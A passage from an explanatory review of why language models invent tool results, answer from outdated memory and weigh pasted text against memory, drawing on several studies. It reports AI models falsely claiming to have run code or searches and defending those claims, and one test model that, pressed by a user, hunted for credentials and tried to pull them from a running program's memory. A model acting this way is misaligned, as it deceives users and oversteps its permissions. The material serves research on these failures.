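| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% |
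| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The reasoning version did worse in all eight pairs, but the size of the gap varied widely. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B give the cleanest comparisons, because each uses the same weights with reasoning switched on or off. Their increases were also among the smallest. For Qwen3-8B, the failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is four more failures in 296 replies and could easily be chance. In the other pairs, the developers trained the two versions differently, so the versions differ in more than reasoning.

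The newer and larger models also fail far less often than the older small ones, with or without reasoning. Kimi K2 invented something in about three of 296 replies in its ordinary version and thirteen in its reasoning version. Yin and colleagues rightly stress that the gap between ordinary and reasoning versions persists at the largest scale, but a developer choosing a model would gain more from avoiding Llama 3.1 8B than from avoiding reasoning.

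### How much of the effect is reasoning?

The strongest evidence that reasoning makes invented tool use worse comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. Training the model to call tools directly raised its failure rate on the no-tool task modestly, while training it to reason before each call raised the rate to 90.2%. On the distractor task, the rate rose from 54.7% to 63.6% with direct calls and to 100% with reasoning. Both kinds of training used the same data, reward and settings, so Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning step.

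The model trained with reasoning also learned more. Average reward on held-out tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.28 with direct training and to 0.45 with reasoning. A model that has learned tool use more thoroughly may also attempt it more often when it shouldn't, whether or not it reasons. Comparing the two models at checkpoints with equal reward would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more. Yin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so this comparison might be feasible, but they don't report one.

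They did rule out the simpler explanation that the training had damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. Its score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, a test of basic instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on the harder ComplexBench. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, the tool-calling test that Akash and Gupta also used, its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Choosing between the two versions by BFCL score would therefore favor the trained one, which invents results nine times out of ten when it has no tools.

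The mathematics training on GSM8K, a set of school problems, raised the failure rate on both tasks. Yin and colleagues conclude that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. The mathematics result fits that conclusion, but they didn't test the same training without the written reasoning, so some other effect of reinforcement learning could have caused the increase.

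They also searched for a cause inside the network, by comparing how the model processed the same inputs before and after training. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations. Let X hold one layer's activations before training, with a row for each input, and let Y hold them afterwards. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how alike the layer makes each pair of inputs. Their similarity is

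CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence. The result is 1 if the layer still relates the inputs to one another in the same way and 0 if the old and new patterns have nothing in common.

After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. Yin and colleagues call this "collateral damage", meaning that training on one subject had disturbed the processing of another. If disturbed tool processing caused the inventions, it should be clearest in the model they trained on tool tasks with reasoning, which failed 90.2% of the time. But their appendix reports that this model's similarity in the early layers fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88, and by nearly as much for mathematics problems as for tool tasks. They used ordinary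 tool tasks for that measurement instead of requests with a missing tool, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop in similarity looks more like a side effect of training than the cause of the inventions.

In a second analysis, Yin and colleagues looked for where in the network an honest reply begins to differ from an invented one. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the activations, using requests that sometimes produced one and sometimes the other. The classifiers did best on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. From the twentieth layer onward, they were right a little over 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Classifiers that saw only the contributions of individual layers did barely better than chance. This suggests that the difference builds up gradually, with no single faulty part. However,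 64% is a weak signal, and the published formula scores each classifier on the whole labelled set, with no mention of separate test examples. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

### Why a model would claim to have run a tool

Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several causes for o3's behaviour, and later experiments make some of them more plausible than others. One is that developers train a model with tools and then people use it without them. Yin and colleagues' tool training fits this explanation exactly. Every example came with a list of tools and a question that needed them, so the training never included a case where the right reply was that the model had no tools. This is the same tool prior, but here it produces a finished result as well as a call. The mathematics training showed that it can't be the only cause.

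A second suggestion concerns rewards. Suppose training pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and let p be the chance that an invented answer happens to be correct. The invention then earns p on average, and an honest admission earns 0, so inventing pays whenever p is above zero. If each wrong answer also costs c, inventing earns

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, a guess has to be right more than half the time to be worth making. Anthropic scores its tests of factual recall this way, by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so that a model gains nothing by guessing wildly.

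This argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would also claim to have run a program on a laptop. A grader that checks only the final answer gives no extra reward for that claim. The claim can raise the reward only if a person or another model reads the whole reply and finds it more convincing. Rewards alone also don't produce the largest effect. Yin and colleagues used the same reward for both kinds of tool training, and without written reasoning the failure rate rose by less than seven points.

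A third possible explanation is that the model is agreeing with the user. Asking a model to run code implies that it can, and an agreeable model may go along with this. The no-tool task invites this error because each request names a tool as though it existed, while the system prompt doesn't mention tools. The user is therefore wrong about the model's tools, which is a slightly different problem from a developer having switched them off. The distractor requests name no tool and still produce more failures, but those failures include misuse of the distractor, so the comparison doesn't show whether agreement is a cause. Giving a model the same requests with and without the tool's name would be a simple way to measure how much agreement matters.

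Pressure from a user can also change what a model does after it has answered honestly. While testing an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded a session in which the model correctly reported that it lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model did not invent anything in response, but it searched the computer's files for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

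The details of o3's stories suggest imitation. A model learns to write from text by people, and people who post code often mention that they ran it on their own machine. They also make copying mistakes and close windows too soon. An assistant that was merely confused about its tools would probably mention the Python tool that OpenAI provides, rather than a laptop, which the human author of a forum post would have. Imitation explains the content of the false claims well, but it can't explain why some models make them so much more often than others that learned from similar text.

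Chowdhury and colleagues also suggested that o3 may have defended itself as it did because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models worked through a problem in hidden text, which the software discarded before the user's next message. When a user asked how o3 had found its prime, the model had to answer from the visible conversation. Its own earlier message there mentioned a program, so describing that program was the most natural continuation. This could explain the excuses about copying errors and closed windows, but not the first false claim, which o3 made before anything had been discarded.

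### When the harness skips the call

Sometimes the model writes a tool call, but the harness fails to run it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied thirteen models with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Unlike the models in the previous tests, these had the tools they needed, but they often reported results without using them.

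In Gurram's harness, the model wrote each tool call on a line beginning "Action:" and ended the task with a line beginning "Final Answer:". The harness had no stop sequence (text that makes the harness halt the model and run the tool, as the end marker does in gpt-oss's format). If the model wrote an action and went straight on to a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and ended the task without running the call, so the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted.

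In one set of runs, writing the action and the final answer together accounted for 462 of the 469 transcripts in which the nine proprietary models made no tool call. The share of transcripts with fabricated results, as counted by a rule, ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for the open model Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model identified.

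The harness made the error possible, but models differed in how often they made it. Among transcripts without a tool call, the judge found an invented result in 28 of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini, 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini, and 272 of 469 (58%) across all nine proprietary models. In the rest, the model's answer stated no result, for example because it had a placeholder instead of the value.

The interface affects a model's behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of transcripts in Gurram's harness, but in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool calls. Simulating the tools seems to have made little difference. When four OpenAI models ran 80 tasks each with simulated tools and then with real ones, the share of fabricated results fell from 13.8% to 11.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gurram's rates are therefore specific to the models and harness tested. Most of the models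 were also old by 2026, and a current one in a well-built harness should do much better.

The study also gives some support to the argument about rewards, because it shows that invented results can easily pass for real ones. Training a model on scores that accept them would reward it for making results up. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of the baseline tasks that Gurram could check. A simple scoring rule, which looks for words from a reference text in the answer, marked it correct on 63.4% of these tasks. A stricter check, which compares the answer with what the right tool call would have returned, marked it correct on 5.6%. Three annotators also judged 100 transcripts against short descriptions of the tasks, and their majority verdict disagreed with the strict check on 18. In eight of those, the model had run no tool and the annotators accepted the plausible result it described.

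A skipped call can't explain o3's claim about a laptop or the restaurant address in Foodville, because no tool was available in either case. But the older Claude models that wrote both a tool call and its result did something close to what Gurram describes. A model trained on many records of tool use has learned from examples in which a result follows almost every call. Normally the harness stops the model after a call and supplies a real result. If nothing stops the model, it will most likely write a result itself.

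In a single unconfirmed anecdote, a model from IBM's open Granite family had a working search tool but simulated a search instead of running one. The user would have seen much the same thing if the model had called the tool and the harness had dropped the call.

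## Answers from memory when search is switched off

A model without web search can also answer from memory without mentioning tools. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer, and advises users to check whether search is on by looking for the search icon or cited web sources.

A model can state outdated facts confidently because it learned them from text that was current when written. A 2024 news article identifies a country's leader in the present tense, and a model trained on thousands of such articles learns to do the same. If the leader changes after the training data ends, the weights contain no sign that the fact is outdated.

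A model's estimate of the current date has the same weakness. In its training documents, "this year" always refers to a year no later than the cutoff. People also keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data has relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. A model with no other information therefore tends to put the current date at its cutoff or somewhat earlier.

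### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. The model insisted that the year was 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, but it replied that he was trying to trick it. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* adds that the model accused him of using fake images and engineered search results.

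Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at that point. After Karpathy switched on the Google Search tool, the model accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologized for its earlier behaviour. All the press reports are based on Karpathy's own posts on X, so they amount to one account of one conversation.

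The screenshots and the live search may have contained much the same news. But a user can forge a screenshot, whereas the harness inserts the result of a tool call, so a model trained to resist manipulation could learn to treat the two differently. The search may also have returned more pages, all agreeing on the date. A single conversation can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Why a date is not enough

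In Karpathy's case, the date came only from the user. Putting it in the system prompt, where it comes from the developer, doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Gemini 3 system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. The user wanted help editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The model's reasoning, as summarized in Google's display, placed that date in the future and treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also treated OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, as an invented model.

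The reasoning is sound apart from its false premise, since if the present were 2024, a prompt dated November 2025 would have to be an error, a story or a test. Seven months earlier, Gemini 2.5 had treated dates from 2025 as errors. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the model had attributed them to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologized for its complete error but still treated the year as 2024, writing that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

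Search results don't always remove the doubt either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, describes several questions a user asked Gemini 3 Pro with search on and the date in the prompt. When asked who led the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the news items it found as "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it treated the date as further evidence that the search results were simulated. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after spending a lot of time on the idea that the situation was hypothetical.

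In those cases, the search results supplied the right answer even though the model doubted them. The same doubt could do more harm without search. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model reasoned that the user wanted a "future forecast" framed as "current news". Without search results, a model following that plan would have only its own predictions to present as news.

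A model that accepts the date is better off, but it still has to work out what the date implies. Suppose a fact has a chance r of changing in any given month, and m months have passed since the cutoff. If the months are independent, the chance that the remembered fact still holds is

(1 − r)^m.

With r at 2% and m at 16, this comes to 72%. A model could use such an estimate to say that its answer is probably still right but needs checking. To find m, it needs to know both its cutoff and today's date. The formula estimates the chance that someone has replaced the old minister, but it can't identify the new one.

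For Gemini 3 Flash, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends telling the model that the year is 2026 and that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. It also recommends enabling search whenever the model may need recent facts. The two dates let the model work out how old its knowledge is, while search gives it newer facts. A developer can also write a missing fact into the prompt, as Anthropic did when it told Claude who was president, but only for events the developer thinks of in advance.

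### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," denied both the invasion and the capture, and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The chatbots from Anthropic and Google got the story right.

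The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about sixteen months before the raid. *Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with such cutoffs. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

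In the Gemini 3 case, search was off until Karpathy enabled it, whereas ChatGPT had a search tool that it apparently didn't use. The two explanations are compatible, since the cutoff explains why the model's memory was wrong and the failure to search explains why the error reached the reader. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after reading of the failure, found that ChatGPT no longer made the mistake, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. A patch would explain the Tow Center's result as well as an inconsistent choice about whether to search would. Neither Marcus nor the Tow Center could see inside OpenAI's systems, so it isn't certain what changed.

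Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, made a similar error. It told Barrett that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". A company spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so spent less computation on the answer, which could then rest on stale data. CJR is too generous in considering the reply technically accurate because it includes a date. The date applies to Maduro's presidency, not to the false statement that there had been no invasion.

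ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, so it couldn't show whether the US had captured Maduro in January 2026. An honest answer would have been that Maduro was president at the cutoff and that ChatGPT couldn't check the report. Instead, ChatGPT treated the event's absence from its memory as evidence that it hadn't happened, which is poor evidence about anything after the cutoff. The denial is also worse for readers than an outdated name would be, because it dismisses accurate news they have read as fake.

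If ChatGPT didn't search on a user's first attempt, a second attempt could trigger a search. But if a developer has removed the search tool, the model relies on the same outdated training data at every attempt.

### The article that ChatGPT could not open

In 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site *The Verge*, gave ChatGPT the web address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, made up the entire summary. *The Verge* had blocked ChatGPT's browsing feature through its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors may not fetch. Willison, in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, described this as a new twist on an older problem, in which ChatGPT made up a page's contents from its address.

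Here the model could browse but had no access to that page. An address often contains words from the headline, which are enough to suggest a topic and a plausible article. The model probably had no memory of the article and guessed its contents, whereas the Maduro case involved outdated memory. A summary also implies that its author has read the text, so this failure resembles the false claims to have searched or run a program. OpenAI's help page now mentions robots.txt among the reasons ChatGPT may be unable to get information from a website.

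### Error rates with and without browsing

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, helps show how often a model errs without search, which single conversations can't. It charts the model's errors on public tests of long answers. In LongFact, the model writes detailed accounts of concepts or objects, and in FActScore it writes biographies. Both tests involve breaking an answer into separate claims and checking each one.

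With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had an error rate of 0.7% on LongFact's concepts, 0.8% on its objects and 1.0% on FActScore, which tests biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. With browsing off, the rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The rate rose most on biographies, to nearly four times its level with browsing. Weaker models did far worse without browsing. The highest FActScore error rate was 37.7% in the chart without browsing and 5.7% in the chart with it, though one chart includes two models that the other leaves out.

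The choice of questions affects the error rate at least as much as browsing does. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in real ChatGPT conversations were incorrect with browsing on, which is higher than any of the model's rates on the public tests with browsing off. An error rate of 1% to 4% on biographies and encyclopedic topics therefore doesn't mean that the model will have the same rate in a product without search.

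OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, for factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second language model with web access looks for errors in each response, and OpenAI reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error. Because the grader checks claims against the current web, an answer that was true at the model's knowledge cutoff but has since become false should count as an error.

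The card shows most of its results as charts, and two websites have relayed the numbers. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, cites Mashable for average hallucination rates that fell when browsing was on. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives lower figures for responses with a major error. These are probably the rates with browsing, because alongside them Aigazine reports an error rate of 0.8% of claims for GPT-5.2. That is close to the rates of under 1% that OpenAI reports with browsing in five subject areas, including current events.

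| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on (probable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

If both columns measure the same thing, browsing roughly halved GPT-5.2's errors. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5.1 with browsing but worse without it, so a developer who chose between them by their scores with search would have picked the worse one for a product without search.

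In a company's announcements, it is easy to miss whether a model was tested with search. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, with a search tool enabled and reasoning effort at its maximum. By the figures in the table, the improvement without browsing was about 14%. OpenAI's later figures for o3, in the system card *ChatGPT agent*, are better than those in o3's own card, and OpenAI attributes the difference to browsing.

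OpenAI has since replaced these models and made its tests harder. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI's discussion doesn't separate results with browsing from results without it. The company warns that it chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

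### Missing knowledge and outdated knowledge

Even a well-controlled comparison of error rates with browsing on and off combines several effects. Search can fill a gap in the model's memory, such as the birthplace of an obscure chemist, or override an outdated memory, such as the name of a chief executive who was replaced after the training cutoff. It can also introduce new errors from bad web pages. Most facts in a biography don't change from year to year, so the rise from 1.0% to 3.7% on FActScore probably reflects gaps in the model's memory far more than outdated facts.

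Not every outdated answer results from a conflict in the prompt. If a user without search simply asks who runs the company, nothing in the context contradicts the old name. The model's memory is out of date, but the model has no way to detect this. A conflict arises when the prompt contains a date that the model treats as suspect, or when the user mentions an event that is missing from the model's memory, as Barrett did. Switching search off can remove a conflict, because the search results may have been the only text that contradicted the model's memory. Separate experiments are needed to measure how strongly a model sticks to a changeable fact when a text contradicts it.

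The wording of the prompt may also matter. In its account of the GPT-5.2 test, OpenAI does not say whether the prompt told the model that browsing was off. A model told that it can't search may hedge or decline, while one that has to infer this from a missing tool may answer as usual. Declining lowers the error rate without making the model more useful, since an answer with no claims contains no false ones. OpenAI partly guards against this in its chart of real conversations by also counting correct claims. In that chart, gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7, so gpt-5-thinking's much lower error rate did not come from saying very little.

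An experiment could isolate the effect of the prompt by keeping search off throughout. The researcher would choose questions whose answers changed after the model's cutoff and ask each one under four prompts: one with no date, one with today's date, one with the date and the cutoff, and one with a notice that search is unavailable. None of these prompts would contain the new answers, so any difference in how often the model stated an outdated fact or denied that a real event had happened would come from the information about the date, the cutoff or search.

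## Which source wins when a text contradicts memory

A model without search can still receive newer information when a user pastes a news article into the conversation or a developer puts a document in the system prompt. If the text contradicts what the model remembers, the model may repeat its memory, adopt the text's answer or point out the disagreement. Researchers have measured these responses since 2021. Some found that models kept giving the answers they had learned, and others found that models accepted almost anything they read. Much of that difference comes from what the researchers put in the text.

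### How the experiment works

An experimenter first records a model's closed-book answer to a question. The experimenter then writes a passage that supports a different answer, places it before the same question and asks again. Repeating this over thousands of questions shows how often the model keeps its remembered answer, adopts the passage's answer or produces something else.

The closed-book step matters because it shows whether a model knew a fact before the text contradicted it. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open models prompts that contradicted facts, including who wrote certain books. The smaller models almost never gave the correct author. Several of them also got every author wrong when asked about the same books without the contradiction, so their answers don't show that they favored the text over memory.

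In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a careful version of the experiment. They asked each model for an answer and a short explanation supporting it. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, for example, ChatGPT answered Martin Ransohoff. The researchers then chose a rival answer, Otto Preminger, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. A separate program checked that each text supported its answer. The researchers also showed the model its own explanation and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, because they considered its memory too weak to test. For ChatGPT, these steps reduced the number of questions from 14,267 to about 7,950.

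The usual summary of the results is the *memorization ratio*, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined as

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and p_s is the share on which it gives the substituted one. In one of their results, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so M is 17/(17 + 47), or 27%. The other 36% of the answers matched neither and drop out of the calculation. A ratio of 27% therefore doesn't mean that the model followed the passage 73% of the time.

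### Swapped names

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google model that is small by current standards, to answer questions using a retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917. When they changed Germany to Taiwan, the model still answered Germany.

They kept the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, without first testing it closed-book, and counted a repeat of that answer after the swap as memory. The ratio depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in training. It was 29.5% for questions from the training set and 27.1% for new questions with answers seen in training, but only 1.5% for new questions with unseen answers.

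On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or a number with a name that made no sense there, such as that of a person or a place, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This result was an early sign that the quality of the text affects the outcome.

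### A hundred passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, argued that testing with a single passage is unrealistic because most systems of this kind read several. They used a T5-based reader that takes up to 100 passages at once, and swapped the answer in every passage that contained it. The memorization ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

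A model's reliance on memory seems to depend more on how many passages it trained with than on how many it is given at test time. On Natural Questions, a model trained with 100 passages per question had a memorization ratio of 1.5% even when tested with one passage, while a model trained with one passage had a ratio of 14.1% in the same test. A single retrieved passage contained the answer about half the time, while a set of 100 contained it 89% of the time, so the model trained with 100 had learned to rely on the passages. Longpre and colleagues had also found that training T5 on less relevant passages made it rely more on memory. The number of passages at test time did have some effect on TriviaQA, where the model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of 13.3% when tested with one passage and 8.5% with 100.

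Chen and colleagues then altered only half of the passages that contained the answer. The model favoured the original answer by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions and by 59% to 15% on TriviaQA. They concluded that a model uses its memory to break ties. The preference weakened when they replaced their randomly picked substitutes with more realistic ones, so the random substitutes may explain some of it.

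They also found that a model can take an answer from a text without understanding it. One question was when the Bills, an American football team, last won their division, and a passage mentioned that the 1995 team won it. The researchers rewrote sentences like this one to say that the team did not win. Even after they negated every sentence containing the answer, the model given 100 passages still gave the original answer 71% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the model remembered the answer or copied it from a negated sentence.

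### Fluent passages

Swapping a name often leaves a passage that makes little sense. If London replaces Washington, D.C. in a sentence about the capital of the USA and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still describes Washington. Xie and colleagues suspected that this incoherence affected models' answers, and they tested eight models on passages with swapped names and on passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. The models often kept to their memory when names were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but the same models nearly always gave the new answer when ChatGPT had written the passage.

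The researchers also mixed passages that supported the model's memory with passages that contradicted it. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works:

| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
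| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

One passage supporting the model's memory made a large difference. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, meaning a preference for evidence that agrees with what the model already believes. The results with one passage on each side only partly support that description. A reader with no memory would choose each side about half the time, and ChatGPT sided with its memory 43.0% of the time, a slight preference for the contradicting text. GPT-4 did favor its memory, and kept to it half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

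A test that shortened the passages gives better evidence of bias, because removing the argument for an answer made a large difference only when the answer contradicted ChatGPT's memory. When the researchers cut ChatGPT's contradicting passage to a bare answer, the share of replies that adopted it fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they cut the supporting passage in the same way, ChatGPT kept to its memory about as often as before.

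The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept to its memory 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting passage came first, while GPT-4's rate barely changed.

### Why 47% and 96% don't contradict each other

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, describes the early results as contradictory, reporting that the models tested by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document about 47% of the time, while those tested by Xie and colleagues followed it about 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is the quality of the evidence, since swapping a name in a document leaves clues that something is wrong, unlike writing a fluent passage.

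The explanation is sound, but the 47% is probably a mistake. Chen and colleagues restate a result from Longpre's paper in which 47% of answers followed the altered passage and only 17% kept to memory. The 96% comes from subtracting ChatGPT's ratio of 3.7% from 100%. The same ratio for Longpre's result is about 27% (17 out of 64), so the gap between the two is much smaller than the one Jeripity Venkata describes.

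The two results also come from very different models, so the gap alone doesn't show that evidence was the cause. Xie and colleagues' direct comparison does, because they gave swapped names and fluent passages to the same models. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect in their 31 models. When they replaced a one-sentence contradiction with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words), every model became more likely to give the text's answer. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and the largest was 57.

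Older models may follow a long passage partly because of its length, and not only because of its fluency. Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the one-sentence contradiction unchanged and put a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. On Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of answers from the text from 29% to 93%, although the filler did not support the false claim. In newer model families, the filler had mixed effects and often made models go back to answering from memory.

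### One text, and a text against an earlier answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing different situations. In one, the prompt contains a single text, and the quality of that text largely decides the outcome. In another, the conversation also contains the model's remembered answer, and how well the model has learned the fact matters most. In a third, the prompt includes an instruction about which source to use, which can override everything else.

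To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and wrote a sentence contradicting the correct answer to each, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In the first condition, the model saw the sentence and the question together. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the user then presented the sentence and asked again. The famous third of the questions are those whose subjects have the most Wikipedia views, and the obscure third are those whose subjects have the fewest. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer.

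| Model | Text alone | After its own answer | Obscure third | Famous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

The last two columns refer to the second condition. In a statistical model of those results, the odds of adopting the false answer fall by an estimated 31% to 40% each time page views multiply by about 2.7 (one unit of log popularity). When the text stood alone, popularity made almost no difference except to Llama.

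The second condition differs from Xie and colleagues' mixed evidence because the text contradicts the model's own earlier reply, not another document. Unlike in the first condition, the user's follow-up message also opens with a warning, "New source disagrees", so some of the drop may be a reaction to the warning. A simpler reminder had less effect on the commercial models. When a single message stated GPT-5.5's previous answer, the model still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time.

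DeepSeek's figures also need careful interpretation. In the second condition, a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, often because the reply was hedged, so it kept its earlier answer only about a fifth of the time.

When the models followed the text, they often didn't know the correct answer to begin with. Without any text, the five models answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* by using only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. They tested newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with false documents they had written about psychology, economics and health. In multiple-choice tests, the models still chose the document's false answer more often than the right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude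 Sonnet 5 kept to their knowledge most often.

The models resisted far more on FaithEval, an existing test whose passages contradict common sense. This may help explain why Gemini 3 rejected real news articles in Karpathy's conversation, even though models in most experiments accept what they read. An article from November 2025 seems obviously impossible to a model that takes the present to be 2024. Gemini 3 had also committed to a year before it saw the articles, as in Jeripity Venkata's second condition, but that condition affected Gemini 2.5 Flash least of the models tested.

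### What makes a model keep to its memory

Famous facts are harder to override in several of these experiments. In Xie and colleagues' mixed-evidence test, GPT-4 kept to its remembered answer 80% of the time on the most popular questions. This is unsurprising, since models see famous facts many times in training, but it doesn't hold for every model. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 218 countries with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered capital came up clearly more often for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B didn't show this effect. They may have trained on enough text to memorize facts about less-discussed countries well too, although the researchers had to estimate how often each country appeared in the training data.

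Larger models answered from memory instead of the text more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of remembered answers across all topics. Larger models have also memorized more facts, which accounts for some of this. But the correlation was still 0.48 on capitals, where nearly all models except the smallest had memorized most of the answers. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the largest commercial models.

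*Post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on how often models answered from memory. It lowered that rate by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3.

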